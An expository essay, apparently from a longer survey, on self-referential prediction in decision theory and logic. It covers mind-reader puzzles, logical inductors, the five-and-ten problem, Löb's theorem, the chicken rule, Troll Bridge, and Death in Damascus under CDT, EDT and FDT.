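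The first is that there may be no closest credence. His example is Omega's rule, except that a credence of 0 leads to a chance of 1/2 instead of 1. The gap between her credence and the chance can be any positive number up to 1/2, but never 0, so whatever credence she has, another would be closer.

He also asks why closeness should mean the ordinary difference between two numbers. A credence of 0.5 is 0.11 away from a chance of 0.61, and a credence of 0 is only 0.1 away from a chance of 0.1. Yet the second error seems worse, because she has ruled out something that happens one time in ten. Under the logarithmic score, her expected penalty for the second error is infinite, while her expected penalty for the first is only about 0.02 more than for a matching credence.

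Reaber's main objection is that it makes no sense to know both your credence and the chance and have them differ at all, and that a small difference is no more sensible than a large one. He allows that actions may be different, since an act that is almost the best available may be more rational than one that is far from it. He and the commenter seem to disagree because the commenter is asking how much the agent will lose through the error, while Reaber is asking whether she can endorse her own belief.

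### Tossing a coin

Several people in the discussion of the Clanging suggest that the agent make herself unpredictable. One proposes that she base her opinion on a quantum random number generator, sampled a few tens of nanoseconds before the deadline. If Omega is tens of feet away, the result can't reach it in time without travelling faster than light, and even a vast number of simulations would give Omega only the odds.

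Choosing a credence at random doesn't help against a mind reader that can see the result. Suppose the agent tosses a coin and adopts a credence of 0.2 if it lands heads and 0.6 if it lands tails. The mind reader sees her credence after the toss and sets the chance at 0.1 after heads or 0.3 after tails, so she is wrong either way.

If Omega knows only the odds, its rule has to specify how it responds to a mixture of credences. Suppose it sets the chance to half their average. With a fair coin choosing between 0.2 and 0.6, the average is 0.4, so the chance is 0.2. If the coin lands heads and gives her a credence of 0.2, she is exactly right. With a heavily biased coin, she can be right nearly all the time. If she adopts a credence of 1 with 1% probability and about 0.0099 otherwise, the average is about 0.0198, and the chance matches her credence 99% of the time.

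But she can be right when the fair coin lands heads only if she is prepared to stick to the plan when it lands tails. She would then know that the chance is 0.2 and still have to have a credence of 0.6. If she were going to correct herself, Omega would have foreseen an average of 0.2 and set the chance at 0.1.

A coin is more useful if she only has to guess which box the monkey is in. If Omega can't foresee the toss, she has a 50% chance of being right wherever it puts the monkey. But the toss isn't evidence of where the monkey is, so it gives her no reason to believe her guess.

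Another commenter points out that the result depends on whether Omega responds to her belief or to what she says. If it responds to what she says, she can announce 0.6, privately believe 0.3, and be right. A friend whose mind Omega ignores could also be right. If he learns that her credence is 0.6, he can be 30% confident that the monkey is in the first box.

### When the reading is inexact

Real measurements of continuous quantities are inexact. A mind reader that can't reliably distinguish a credence of 0 from a credence of 0.001 can't respond to them with very different chances. Reaber argues that an agent who is sure the reading is inexact in this way should work with a continuous response function, which must have a fixed point by Simon's argument about elections.

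For example, suppose Omega's errors replace the jump at 0 with a steep slope. The chance falls in a straight line from 1 at a credence of 0 to 0.005 at a credence of 0.01, and is p/2 after that. The agent can then have a credence of about 0.00995 and be right. If the harsher rule's jump becomes a straight line from 1 at 0.49 to 0 at 0.51, a credence of 0.5 gives the lamp a 50% chance of lighting. Reaber sees a weakness here, because the agent has to be sure that the mind reader can't do better, and a rational agent might not be.

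One of the commenters on the Clanging raises the same possibility for computers. A program that receives a real number one digit at a time has to start giving its answer after reading finitely many digits, so it can't respond very differently to two numbers that share those digits. Any function it can compute is therefore continuous and has a fixed point. But an agent with limited time is likely to finish with an exact fraction, such as 7/10, and a program can respond very differently to two exact fractions, however close they are. It could set the chance by adding 1/2 to her credence and subtracting 1 if the result is 1 or more, which would always make her wrong by 1/2. A credence of 0.7 would give a chance of 0.2, and 0.2 would give 0.7.

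Continuity may not be enough if the mind reader takes two readings. Reaber considers a rule that sets the chance at |x − y|, where x is her credence at the first reading and y is her credence at the second. If her credence stays the same throughout, the chance is 0, so her credence can be right only if it is also 0.

Suppose that she remembers x when she chooses y. If x is above 0, the only value of y that matches the chance is x/2, so the chance will be x/2. If x is 0, the chance will equal y, so any second credence will be right. If she would then become certain, the chance will be 1. The chance therefore depends on her first credence exactly as it does under Omega's rule. The jump at 0 comes from her own behaviour between the readings, since the mind reader's rule has no jump.

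### When the agent misreads herself

People also know their own beliefs only inexactly. Roush (2016) argues in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* that this need not be irrational, and that even someone who is badly mistaken about what she believes need not be open to a set of bets that she is sure to lose.

An agent who misreads her own beliefs, like the classmate who took himself for a pessimist, only needs a credence that matches the chance she expects. With Reaber's mind reader, which sets the chance at 0.9 or 0.1, a credence of 1/2 matches if she thinks her credence is as likely to be above 1/2 as not. The expected chance is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. In the Clanging, a credence of 0.01 would also match the expected chance if she thought there was about a 0.5% chance that her credence was 0.

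Her belief now fits everything she knows, but it still doesn't match the chance, which the mind reader has set at 0.9 or 0.1. She doesn't know which. Reaber also doubts that people could reliably use this escape, because they can't control exactly how they misread themselves.

He then describes two cases in which neither the agent nor the mind reader needs to be precise. In the first, the agent is in a room with a brain scanner that glows when her credence in some proposition is high:

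- If the scanner is dark, it starts to glow when her credence rises to somewhere between 0.7 and 0.8.
- If it is glowing, it goes dark when her credence falls to somewhere between 0.3 and 0.2.
- At an unannounced moment it pops and stops responding. The chance of the proposition is then about 0.1 if the scanner is glowing and about 0.9 if it is dark.

Suppose the scanner is dark, so her credence must be below 0.8. If she expected it to stay dark until the pop, she would expect a chance of 0.9 and her credence would be too low. So she must think it might light up before then. If her credence rises to 0.75 and the scanner lights up, her situation is reversed, and her credence should apparently fall to about 0.25. That may turn the scanner off again. Her credence could keep rising and falling until the pop, though Reaber admits he doesn't know what new information would make her change her mind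 each time.

The second case, A Guessing Game, needs no scanner. Some time after time t, the questioner asks the agent whether her credence in a proposition at t was more likely to have been above 1/2 or not. If she answers that it was probably 1/2 or less, the questioner sets the chance of the proposition at about 0.9. For any other answer, the questioner sets it at about 0.1. The agent intends to answer honestly. She has no clock, but by the time she hears the question, she will be sure that t has passed.

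She can't settle on a low credence, because she will realise that her honest answer will make the chance high. She can't settle on a high one either. Reaber thinks her only hope is to have a credence close to 1/2 as t approaches, then move towards 0.9 or 0.1 once she knows her answer. But it isn't clear what would make her credence change before she answers if she learns nothing new about what it was at t. She might stay uncertain if she gave her answer in a funny voice, so that she couldn't tell whether it counted. But as Reaber notes, a rule about what to believe can hardly require this.

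He concludes that agents like us probably can't face a situation in which every exact credence is wrong, but he worries that A Guessing Game comes close, and the game requires only someone who will ask an honest person a question.

### Probabilities for sentences about probabilities

The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express the liar sentence. Sentences like L might seem to create the same obstacle for a reasoning system that assigns probabilities to its own statements about probability.

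Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way around it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls their result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Their system gives each sentence φ a probability P(φ), including sentences about P. If P(φ) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does.

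If L is the sentence "P(L) is below 1/2", there are three possibilities:

- If P(L) is below 1/2, the system is certain of this and therefore certain of L. P(L) would then be 1.
- If P(L) is above 1/2, the system is certain of that and therefore certain that L is false. P(L) would then be 0.
- If P(L) is exactly 1/2, the system is certain that it lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and so on. It is never certain which side of 1/2 it is on, or that it is on neither.

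Only the last is consistent. The system can determine its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not exactly, so it can be uncertain about L. If we treat its probability for L as exactly 1/2, L is false, because 1/2 is not below 1/2. The system's squared error is therefore 1/4, the lowest anyone could achieve for L.

The proof that such probabilities exist for every sentence at once uses a fixed-point theorem that allows a response function to have a set of values at a single point. At a credence of 1/2, the function for L can take any value from 0 to 1. On a graph, this fills the jump with a vertical line, which contains the point where the credence and the response are both 1/2. The theorem doesn't give a way to compute the probabilities.

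*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable reasoner called a logical inductor, which assigns credences to mathematical sentences and revises them every day as it proves more theorems. Its credences work like market prices, so if its credence in a sentence is 0.8, a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true costs $0.80. To count as a logical inductor, a reasoner must set prices that no efficiently computable trading strategy can exploit for unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

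Suppose each day n has a new sentence, "The credence in this sentence on day n is below 0.8." If the price were always 0.7, every sentence would be true, and a trader could make $0.30 on each ticket. If it were always 0.9, every sentence would be false, and a trader could profit by selling. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states that for any fraction p strictly between 0 and 1, a logical inductor's credence in such sentences with threshold p converges to p.

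The same work illustrates this with a friend who owns a high-precision brain scanner. The friend asks you to assign a probability to the claim "At 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will assign this claim a probability below 80%." If you become confident that the claim is true, your confidence in it should drop, and if you become confident that it is false, your confidence in it should rise. You end up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show your probability as below 80%.

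Each day's sentence is either true or false, so a credence near 0.8 is never close to the truth on any one day. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a logical inductor keeps giving sentences credences near 0.8 over many days, and the proportion of those sentences that are true converges, then that proportion converges to 80%. The inductor's credence would therefore be slightly below the threshold on about four days in five, and at the threshold or slightly above it on the rest.

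A logical inductor also learns what its own credences are, but only with a margin of error around any boundary, which shrinks over time but need not disappear. This margin resembles the imperfect introspection that helped Reaber's agent, except that here it is a provable feature of the reasoner.

Liar sentences also limit how far a reasoner should trust its future self. Normally, if you learn that you will be more than 80% confident of a claim after more thought, you should be at least that confident now. But suppose the claim is "My later credence in this sentence will be below 80%." If you learn that your later credence will be above 80%, you can conclude that the sentence is false. Your present self then knows better than your later self, just as an onlooker knows better than the person who reads Buridan's sentence. Logical inductors therefore satisfy only a weaker principle of self-trust,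 in which the reasoner learns its later credence approximately.

One commenter on the Clanging wonders what would happen if Omega played its trick on a logical inductor. The theorem about liar sentences doesn't cover Omega's rule, but similar pressure from traders might push the credence towards 0, where the error is tiny. This would take many rounds, and the agent in front of the two boxes has only an hour and a single monkey. The guarantees for logical inductors also hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is.

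## An agent given a proof of its own action

The mind readers discussed so far respond to an agent's credence about a lamp or a monkey. A predictor can make her wrong about her own next act only if she has a belief about that act. Some philosophers hold that she can't rationally have one while she is still choosing. If they are right, a predictor has no such belief to manipulate until she has decided, and by then her belief comes from her own decision.

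### Betting on one's own choice

Spohn wrote in 1977 that "probably anyone will find it absurd" to suppose that people have subjective probabilities for things under their own control. Hájek quotes this remark in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* and says he does not find it absurd.

The best-known argument for Spohn's view is about betting. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain should pay up to $7 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, and many philosophers measure credences by such prices. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) considers a bet on the agent's own choice. Suppose the agent values going right at the fork at $8 and going left at $5. Someone offers her a $9 ticket that pays $10 if she goes right.

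| | Buys the ticket | Doesn't buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Goes right | $9 | $8 |
| Goes left | −$4 | $5 |

She should buy the ticket and go right. She would do the same at any price below $10, because she can make sure that the ticket pays. If betting prices measure credences, she is already certain that she will go right.

If a ticket on going left also pays $10, she gains by buying it at any price below $7 and going left. Her prices then imply a credence of 1 that she will go right and 0.7 that she will go left. These add up to 1.7, but coherent credences would add up to at most 1. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, explains Spohn and Levi's view that her willingness to bet depends on what she would gain from the bet and what the act is already worth to her, not on the odds.

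Levi adds that an act is open to an agent only if she regards it as a serious possibility. If she were certain of going right, she would have only one option, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. He avoids this by denying her a credence in going right. He claims only that this credence would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in her deliberation, not that having it would be contradictory.

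Rabinowicz objects that the agent might buy the ticket and then fail to go right, so her willingness to do both doesn't show what she would pay for the ticket alone. Levi replies that an agent in control of her choice can buy the ticket and go right as a single option, and that if she doubts she will carry it out, she is predicting her behaviour instead of choosing it.

This reply defends the price of $10, but it also makes the price a poor measure of belief. An undecided agent might buy the ticket for $9.99 because it gives her a reason to go right, even if before the offer she was not nearly certain that she would. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that much of this dispute is about terminology. If credences are defined by betting, as in a model based on Frank Ramsey's work, an agent has no credence in her own act, but a trivial extension of the model gives her one.

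Hájek also thinks Levi expects too much of a rational agent. The agent may doubt that she will choose rationally. Even if she is certain she will, she can be uncertain what she will do until she has worked out which option is rational. An agent who saw the answer immediately would not need to deliberate.

A ban on these credences would also rule out credences about other subjects. Hájek imagines deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, knowing that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence that he will go to Iraq, he can't have one that she will be worried either. His credences would also have to vanish when he started deliberating and reappear when he finished, although conditionalization allows neither change. These are serious problems for a ban supported mainly by a betting test that measures the wrong thing.

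### Reasons that refer to the choice

Gaifman's comparison with the liar paradox leads him to a similar ban. Under his acyclicity principle, an agent's reasons for choosing an act may refer to the act and its alternatives, but not to her choosing it. He makes an exception for acts meant as signals, such as meeting a friend at the airport so that she knows you chose to come.

Gaifman illustrates it with a modern Cassandra. Eve is thinking of lending $1,000 to her friend Clive, who promises to repay her with interest. If refusing is worth 0, Gaifman's figures make lending worth 8.9 by Eve's own estimates and −3.3 by Cassandra's. Cassandra, who has an excellent record, warns Eve against lending the money and predicts that she will lend it anyway.

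Suppose Eve gives Cassandra's estimates a weight of 0.8 and her own a weight of 0.2. Lending is then worth −0.86, so she should refuse. But if she refuses, Cassandra's second prediction is false, which damages Cassandra's record. If Cassandra's weight drops to 0.7, lending is worth 0.36, so Eve should lend. That would make the prediction true and raise Cassandra's weight again, so Eve will regret either choice as soon as she makes it.

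Gaifman's solution excludes the second prediction from Eve's deliberation. Its accuracy will later be evidence for or against Cassandra's expertise, but Eve can't use that expertise as a reason for her choice and also use the choice as evidence of the expertise. So she refuses the loan. Gaifman derives both Spohn's and Levi's bans from his principle, because any estimate of how likely Eve is to choose an act refers to her choosing it.

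The principle gives Eve a way out, and it would stop a predictor from trapping people with a pair of predictions like Cassandra's. But it only restricts how she may use a credence about her own choice, and doesn't show that she has none. Gaifman calls such credences harmless if they don't affect the deliberation. In CDT they sometimes do affect it, as with the pauper whose best choice depended on how likely he was to buy the armour. Levi accepts the consequence and counts it against CDT.

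The philosopher James Joyce thinks it unnecessary to ban people from having credences about their own actions just to stop them reasoning "I am likely to do this, so I should". In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Amanda Askell replies that a rebel who enjoys proving a prediction machine wrong commits no fallacy if he takes its predictions about him into account.

Askell then supposes that the rebel is his own prediction machine, good at predicting his acts and inclined to do the opposite of what he predicts. Either he predicts wrongly or he fails to rebel. He may be unable to rebel if he can't help forming an accurate prediction between deciding to act and acting. Askell concludes that deliberation sometimes makes accurate prediction impossible, but not always, which is a weaker conclusion than Levi's.

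### Certain and still undecided

Hieronymi (2026) argues in *Prediction and Decision* that an agent can be certain what she will decide and still have to decide it. Hieronymi distinguishes the question of whether you *will* do something, which you answer with evidence, from the question of whether *to* do it, which you answer with reasons for doing it. Suppose your therapist tells you that you will adopt a child, and you trust her completely. You may be certain that you will adopt before you see the reasons that will persuade you to. As you come to see them, you don't need to forget what she told you, and your confidence in her may grow.

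Hieronymi answers the objection that a choice requires an open future by arguing that the future only has to depend on the choice. An outcome that depends on your decision can still be certain, because the decision can be certain too. Nor does uncertainty make an outcome depend on you. For example, if you have a 30% risk of developing an incurable genetic disease, nothing you decide will change that risk.

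She also imagines neuroscientists who put a chip in your brain to control what you think. They tell you they will send you for a walk at lunchtime, and you believe them. Your belief alone won't make you walk. To make you walk intentionally, they have to make you *decide* to walk, and you will decide for reasons such as wanting fresh air. These neuroscientists are about as powerful as a predictor can be, and your belief about what you will do is true.

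A problem arises when an agent expects to do something other than what she thinks she should do. For example, Professor Procrastinate is invited to write a review and has good reason to write it, but he knows he would put it off. Hieronymi thinks he should find a way to make himself write it, such as by placing a side bet, and decline the invitation if he can't.

A predictor could exploit this sensible advice. Suppose it falsely convinces a reliable reviewer that he would never finish a review he accepted. He correctly expects to decline, but he is wrong about what he would have done if he had accepted, and he never finds out because he declines. The same thing can happen to an agent that has no credences and reasons only by proof.

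### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a program that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It has a copy of its own source code and that of its surroundings, which pay out whatever amount it takes. It searches for a proof of a sentence of this form:

"If I take the 5, I get $x, and if I take the 10, I get $y."

The program searches for a proof that if it takes the 5 it gets x, and if it takes the 10 it gets y, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. If it runs out of time, it takes the 10. Given enough time, it always finds such a proof and takes the 5, even though the 10 is better.

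The reason is that, in logic, "If A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. When the program takes the 5, it doesn't take the 10, so "If I take the 10, I get $0" and "If I take the 10, I get a million dollars" are both true.

Let P be the sentence "If I take the 5, I get $5, and if I take the 10, I get $0." The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable. With enough time, the program finds a proof that favours the 5 and takes it.
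2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The program's proof system can reproduce these steps, so it can prove this conditional.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The program finds a proof and takes the 5.

Löb's theorem (1955) applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. The short proof uses a self-referential sentence C, similar to the liar sentence: "If C is provable, then P is true."

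Suppose that C is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that C is provable. Together with C, this gives a proof of P. By assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if C is provable, P is true, which is the statement C itself. The system has now proved C, so it can also prove that C is provable, and P follows.

Demski and Garrabrant call the program's proof that the 10 is worth nothing a "spurious proof", though it contains no false step. The program can even prove correctly that it will take the 5. But the sentence it has proved about the 10 is true only because it won't take the 10, and the program mistakenly uses that sentence to predict what it would get if it did. More reasoning doesn't correct this mistake, because the proof is valid and the program never takes the 10 and sees what happens.

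People can make equally absurd predictions about acts they won't perform. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5. Her prediction is harmless because it is about the worse option, whereas the program's is about the better one.

### Whoever orders the proofs

This program is biased because finding a proof can only make it take the 5. Demski and Garrabrant also consider a program that accepts the first proof it finds about what both acts yield, then takes the act with the higher payoff. Its choice depends on the order in which it finds the proofs.

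| First proof it finds | What it takes | Why the sentence about the 10 is true |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 yields $5 and the 10 yields $10 | the 10 | It takes the 10 and gets $10 |
| The 5 yields $5 and the 10 yields $0 | the 5 | It doesn't take the 10 |

Vladimir_Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, gives a similar example using Newcomb's problem. "If I take one box, I get $1,000,000" and "If I take both, I get $1,000" are true whatever the program does. But if the program's list of proofs happens to begin with "If I take one box, I get $0", it takes both boxes, which makes that statement true too.

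A predictor that supplies the proofs can therefore choose the program's act. The predictor doesn't have to lie, and the program can check every line of the proofs. Like the complier at the fork, the program makes whatever it is told come true, but it is told about payoffs rather than its act.

Searching for short proofs first helps in the simplest case, because it is easy to prove that the surroundings pay out whatever the program takes. But if someone replaced the surroundings with a complicated mechanism that provably does the same thing, the legitimate proof would become longer, while a spurious proof can bypass the mechanism and stay almost as short. The predictor could therefore control which proof the program finds first without changing the program.

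Adding some uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either. A program that is 95% sure it faces this choice can make the same mistake when it reasons about the case where it does. Demski and Garrabrant also imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and other things would go badly. This small chance lets the agent calculate what to expect from going right, but only for the case where it is broken. If it always goes left because of that calculation, its reasoning has gone wrong.

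### Playing chicken

Programmers can block spurious proofs by making the program take any action it proves it won't take. Before it compares payoffs, it searches for a proof that it won't take the 10, and if it finds one, it takes the 10. It does the same for the 5. This is known as "playing chicken" with the proof system, and Vladimir_Nesov calls it the "diagonal step".

Suppose the proof system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its opposite. Then the program can't find such a proof:

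1. Suppose the search finds a proof that the program won't take the 10.
2. By the rule, the program takes the 10.
3. Its run is a finite calculation, and the proof system can reproduce it step by step. The system can therefore also prove that the program takes the 10.
4. The system has proved both a sentence and its opposite, so it is inconsistent.

The program also can't prove in time that it *will* take the 5. It takes exactly one of the two amounts, so such a proof would quickly lead to a proof that it won't take the 10.

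This also removes the spurious proofs. The program can easily prove "If I take the 10, I get $10" from how its surroundings work. If it could also prove "If I take the 10, I get $0", the two would together imply that it won't take the 10, and the chicken rule would apply. If the genuine proof has length L, a spurious proof no longer than L would lead to a proof of "I won't take the 10" only a few steps longer than 2L, so the chicken search has to go just slightly beyond 2L. One commenter points out that the limit on the search is part of the program, so raising it might make the proofs longer. Vladimir_Nesov concedes that this is possible, though not in his example, where the genuine proofs don't depend on how the program works.

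The program uses this double bind to protect itself from learning its act too early, whereas Omega used a similar contradiction to make every credence wrong. The program can still prove what each act would yield, which is all it needs to choose. Once it has chosen, anyone can prove what it did by retracing its calculation. Vladimir_Nesov also describes a version with an oracle that immediately answers whether a sentence is provable. In that version, if the system is sound (it proves only truths), it can *never* prove what the program will do.

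He suggests that a program might also benefit from not learning a predictor's decision. In Newcomb's problem, a program with far more computing power than the predictor could reproduce the predictor's calculation and learn whether the opaque box is full. It would then take both boxes, so a predictor that foresees this leaves the box empty.

Vladimir_Nesov's remedy is to have the program take both boxes if it finds an early proof that the predictor expects it to take one. A predictor that fills the box only after proving that the program will take one box can't be wrong, so the program shouldn't find such a proof. The program may still be able to prove that if it takes one box, that box is full, and act on this before it has simulated the predictor. Nesov leaves open whether this can be made rigorous. The researcher Wei Dai asks how the program would know which parts of the world to treat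 this way, and the proposal doesn't fully specify this.

### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule doesn't stop every argument of this kind. In Troll Bridge, a thought experiment by Sam Eisenstat, a program must decide whether to cross a bridge. If it crosses, a troll will destroy the bridge if and only if the program's proof system is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0, and being on the bridge when it is destroyed is worth −10.

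Suppose the program follows the chicken rule, so it first looks for a proof that it won't cross and crosses if it finds one. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher proven payoff. Let T be the sentence "If I cross, I get −10."

1. Suppose that T is provable. The program can also prove that staying yields 0, so comparing payoffs gives it no reason to cross.
2. It would therefore cross only if it had found a proof that it *won't* cross, which would trigger the chicken rule. (A second proof that crossing pays more would contradict T unless the program stays, so it would amount to the same thing.)
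3. The system could then prove both that the program crosses and that it doesn't, so it would be inconsistent.
4. The troll would destroy the bridge, and the program would get −10. So if T is provable, T is true.
5. The system can reproduce this argument. By Löb's theorem, T is provable, and the program stays where it is.

If the system is consistent, the program has given up 10 and gained nothing. The chicken rule worked in the five-and-ten problem because a legitimate proof contradicted the spurious one. Here, a legitimate proof that crossing is worth 10 would have to show that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

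The program treats crossing as a sign that its own logic is inconsistent. An onlooker would object that crossing can't make arithmetic inconsistent, and would hold the system's consistency fixed when comparing the two acts, as a CDT agent does with the contents of the opaque box. But a program that reasons only from provable conditionals can't express the difference between a sign of inconsistency and a cause of it.

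### Trying things at random

Another remedy is for the program to try each act occasionally. Demski and Garrabrant call this epsilon-exploration, after the small probability ε with which it happens. A program that faces the five-and-ten problem many times will sometimes take the $10 by chance and learn that it isn't worthless.

This works only if the program can't predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. One way to prevent this is to have the program take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do, which is a probabilistic version of the chicken rule. Exploration also needs repeated trials, so it doesn't help an agent that faces a choice only once.

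If the program sometimes crosses the bridge at random to explore, crossing no longer shows that its system is inconsistent, so the proof of T fails. The program would also learn from a random crossing that the bridge is safe. But if the troll also destroys the bridge whenever the program crosses at random, the program learns never to cross, even though a deliberate crossing would have been safe.

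Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which the mistake goes the other way. A program that explores at random applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer, who can read its source code, wants to hire someone who would never steal. A random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer can't foresee it or dismisses it as an anomaly. A program that learned from such thefts would conclude that it benefits from stealing. If it then made a habit of stealing, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire the program.

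## A predictor that punishes whatever it predicts

In Troll Bridge, the program could avoid harm by staying where it was. Other predictors leave an agent no safe choice, because they foresee what she will do and make sure that it is the wrong thing. The standard example is *Death in Damascus*, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death is surprised to see him there, because their appointment is in Aleppo the next day. Death tells the man only that he is coming for him tomorrow, so the man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him.

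In the version that philosophers discuss, Death predicted weeks ago where each person would be and wrote the predictions in an appointment book. An agent dies if she is in the city recorded for her, and otherwise survives. Suppose that Death's predictions are perfect, that survival adds 1,000 to her utility, and that the trip to Aleppo subtracts 1.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
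|---|---|---|
| She stays in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |
| She flees to Aleppo | 999 | −1 |

An EDT agent stays in Damascus, because if she stays, Death will be there and she gets 0, and if she flees, he will be in Aleppo and she gets −1. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for a trip that lowers her payoff by only 0.1, since she dies either way and can only avoid that loss. An FDT agent also stays. The entry in Death's book depends on a prediction of her decision procedure, so when she imagines fleeing, she also imagines that the entry is Aleppo.

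CDT gives no such simple answer. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent can choose without knowing how likely the million is to be there. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, points out that this shortcut fails against Death, because each city is better in one of the two columns. The agent therefore needs a credence d that Death will be in Damascus. By CDT's calculation, her options are worth

- Staying: 1,000(1 − d)
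- Fleeing: 999d − (1 − d) = 1,000d − 1

The two are equal when d = 0.5005. She should flee if d is higher and stay if it is lower. But she trusts Death's predictions, so d is also her credence that she will be in Damascus. This assumes, against Levi, that she can have such a credence while she deliberates. If she is 90% sure that she will stay, staying is worth 100 and fleeing is worth 899. CDT therefore favours whichever city she thinks she won't choose.

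The Unexpected Clanging needed a mind reader whose rule had a jump in it. Here the jump comes from CDT, whose advice switches from one city to the other as her credence passes 0.5005. Yudkowsky and Soares list four ways in which the agent's deliberation might end:

- She flees while still convinced that she is going to stay, or the reverse.
- She revises her plans all night and is still doing so when Death arrives.
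- She gives up after a few rounds and goes wherever the last calculation pointed.
- She settles on a credence between 0 and 1, and lets some process that she can't predict, but Death can, choose the city.

In the first of these, she believes the opposite of what she is doing, although Death hasn't tried to deceive her. She formed a belief about where she would be, acted on it, and didn't notice that her decision had made it false.

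FDT doesn't save her life either. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a problem can be unfair to one kind of agent. If someone punishes everyone who acts the same way as a copy of a certain FDT agent, that agent always loses, while a CDT or EDT agent might win. They think the fair comparison would be with a CDT agent facing a copy of herself, but they don't know how to convert problems this way in general.

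### Deliberating until nothing changes

An act is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent is sure that she will perform it. By CDT's standards, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable act in Newcomb's problem. Neither choice of city is ratifiable in Death in Damascus, because being sure of either is a reason to prefer the other. Philosophers call this decision instability, and *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) identifies it as the source of CDT's difficulty with the case.

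The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed that agents should deliberate in small steps instead of changing their minds completely each time. Suppose the agent starts out 80% confident that she will stay. Staying is then worth 200 and fleeing 799. Weighted by how likely she thinks each act is, they average 319.8, which is the value of her present indecision. Fleeing is worth more than that, so she becomes slightly more inclined to flee. This changes her credence about where Death will be, and she calculates again. At 60%, staying is worth 400, fleeing 599 and her indecision 479.6, so she leans further toward fleeing. At 50.05%, both acts are worth 499.5, so she has no reason to move further and has reached a deliberational equilibrium.

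Arntzenius (2007) holds in *No Regrets* that if someone can tell in advance that she will wish she had chosen differently, she isn't fully rational. He takes this maxim from Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien". He dismisses the complaint that CDT agents end up poorer than others in Newcomb's problem, but accepts that decision instability is a problem for them. In his solution, deliberational decision theory, the agent deliberates until she reaches an equilibrium and treats the resulting mixture of probabilities as her decision. Joyce recommends a similar process. At the equilibrium, the agent is indifferent between the two cities and may go to either.

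If she lets an unpredictable thought decide, with a 50.05% chance of staying, her credence that she will stay now matches the chance, as far as she can tell. But CDT still assigns each city a value of 499.5, nearly half the value of her life, even though she is certain to die. Someone who knows how Death works would expect her to average −0.4995, because she pays for a pointless journey 49.95% of the time. An EDT or FDT agent also dies but never pays for the camel.

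### The button

The philosopher Andy Egan published a case in 2007 in which one of the two acts looks plainly foolish. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but not enough to die for it. He is fairly sure he isn't a psychopath, but he believes that hardly anyone except a psychopath would press the button.

To see what CDT recommends, suppose that a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to Paul, that his own death is worth −100, and that leaving things as they are is worth 0. Suppose also that 95% of people who would press are psychopaths, compared with 1% of those who wouldn't. If Paul's credence that he will press is x, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95x + 0.01(1 − x), and CDT values pressing at

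8.9 − 103.4x.

If Paul is sure that he won't press the button, pressing is worth 8.9, so under CDT he should apparently press. The value of pressing falls to −94.5 once he is sure that he will press. Egan considered this a counterexample to CDT, because most people think that Paul obviously shouldn't press.

Joyce replies that Paul has stopped thinking too soon. As Paul becomes inclined to press, he gains evidence that he is a psychopath, and this evidence bears directly on what pressing would do to him. He loses nothing by taking it into account, so he should do so before he acts. He then reaches an equilibrium where his credence that he will press is about 8.6%, and pressing and refraining are both worth 0. Schwarz similarly argues that a rational CDT agent who keeps track of his own deliberation couldn't decide to press, because by then refraining would look much better. He couldn't decide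 to refrain either, because he would then be confident that he was no psychopath, and pressing would look better again.

This answers the charge that CDT tells Paul to kill himself, but it doesn't explain why he should leave the button alone, since CDT permits either choice at the equilibrium. If he lets a random process choose with the equilibrium probabilities, he presses 8.6% of the time and his average result is about −8.1, compared with 0 if he never presses. An EDT agent refrains. An FDT agent has to ask whether psychopaths differ from other people in their decision procedure or only in something that accompanies it, like the lesion in the smoking case.

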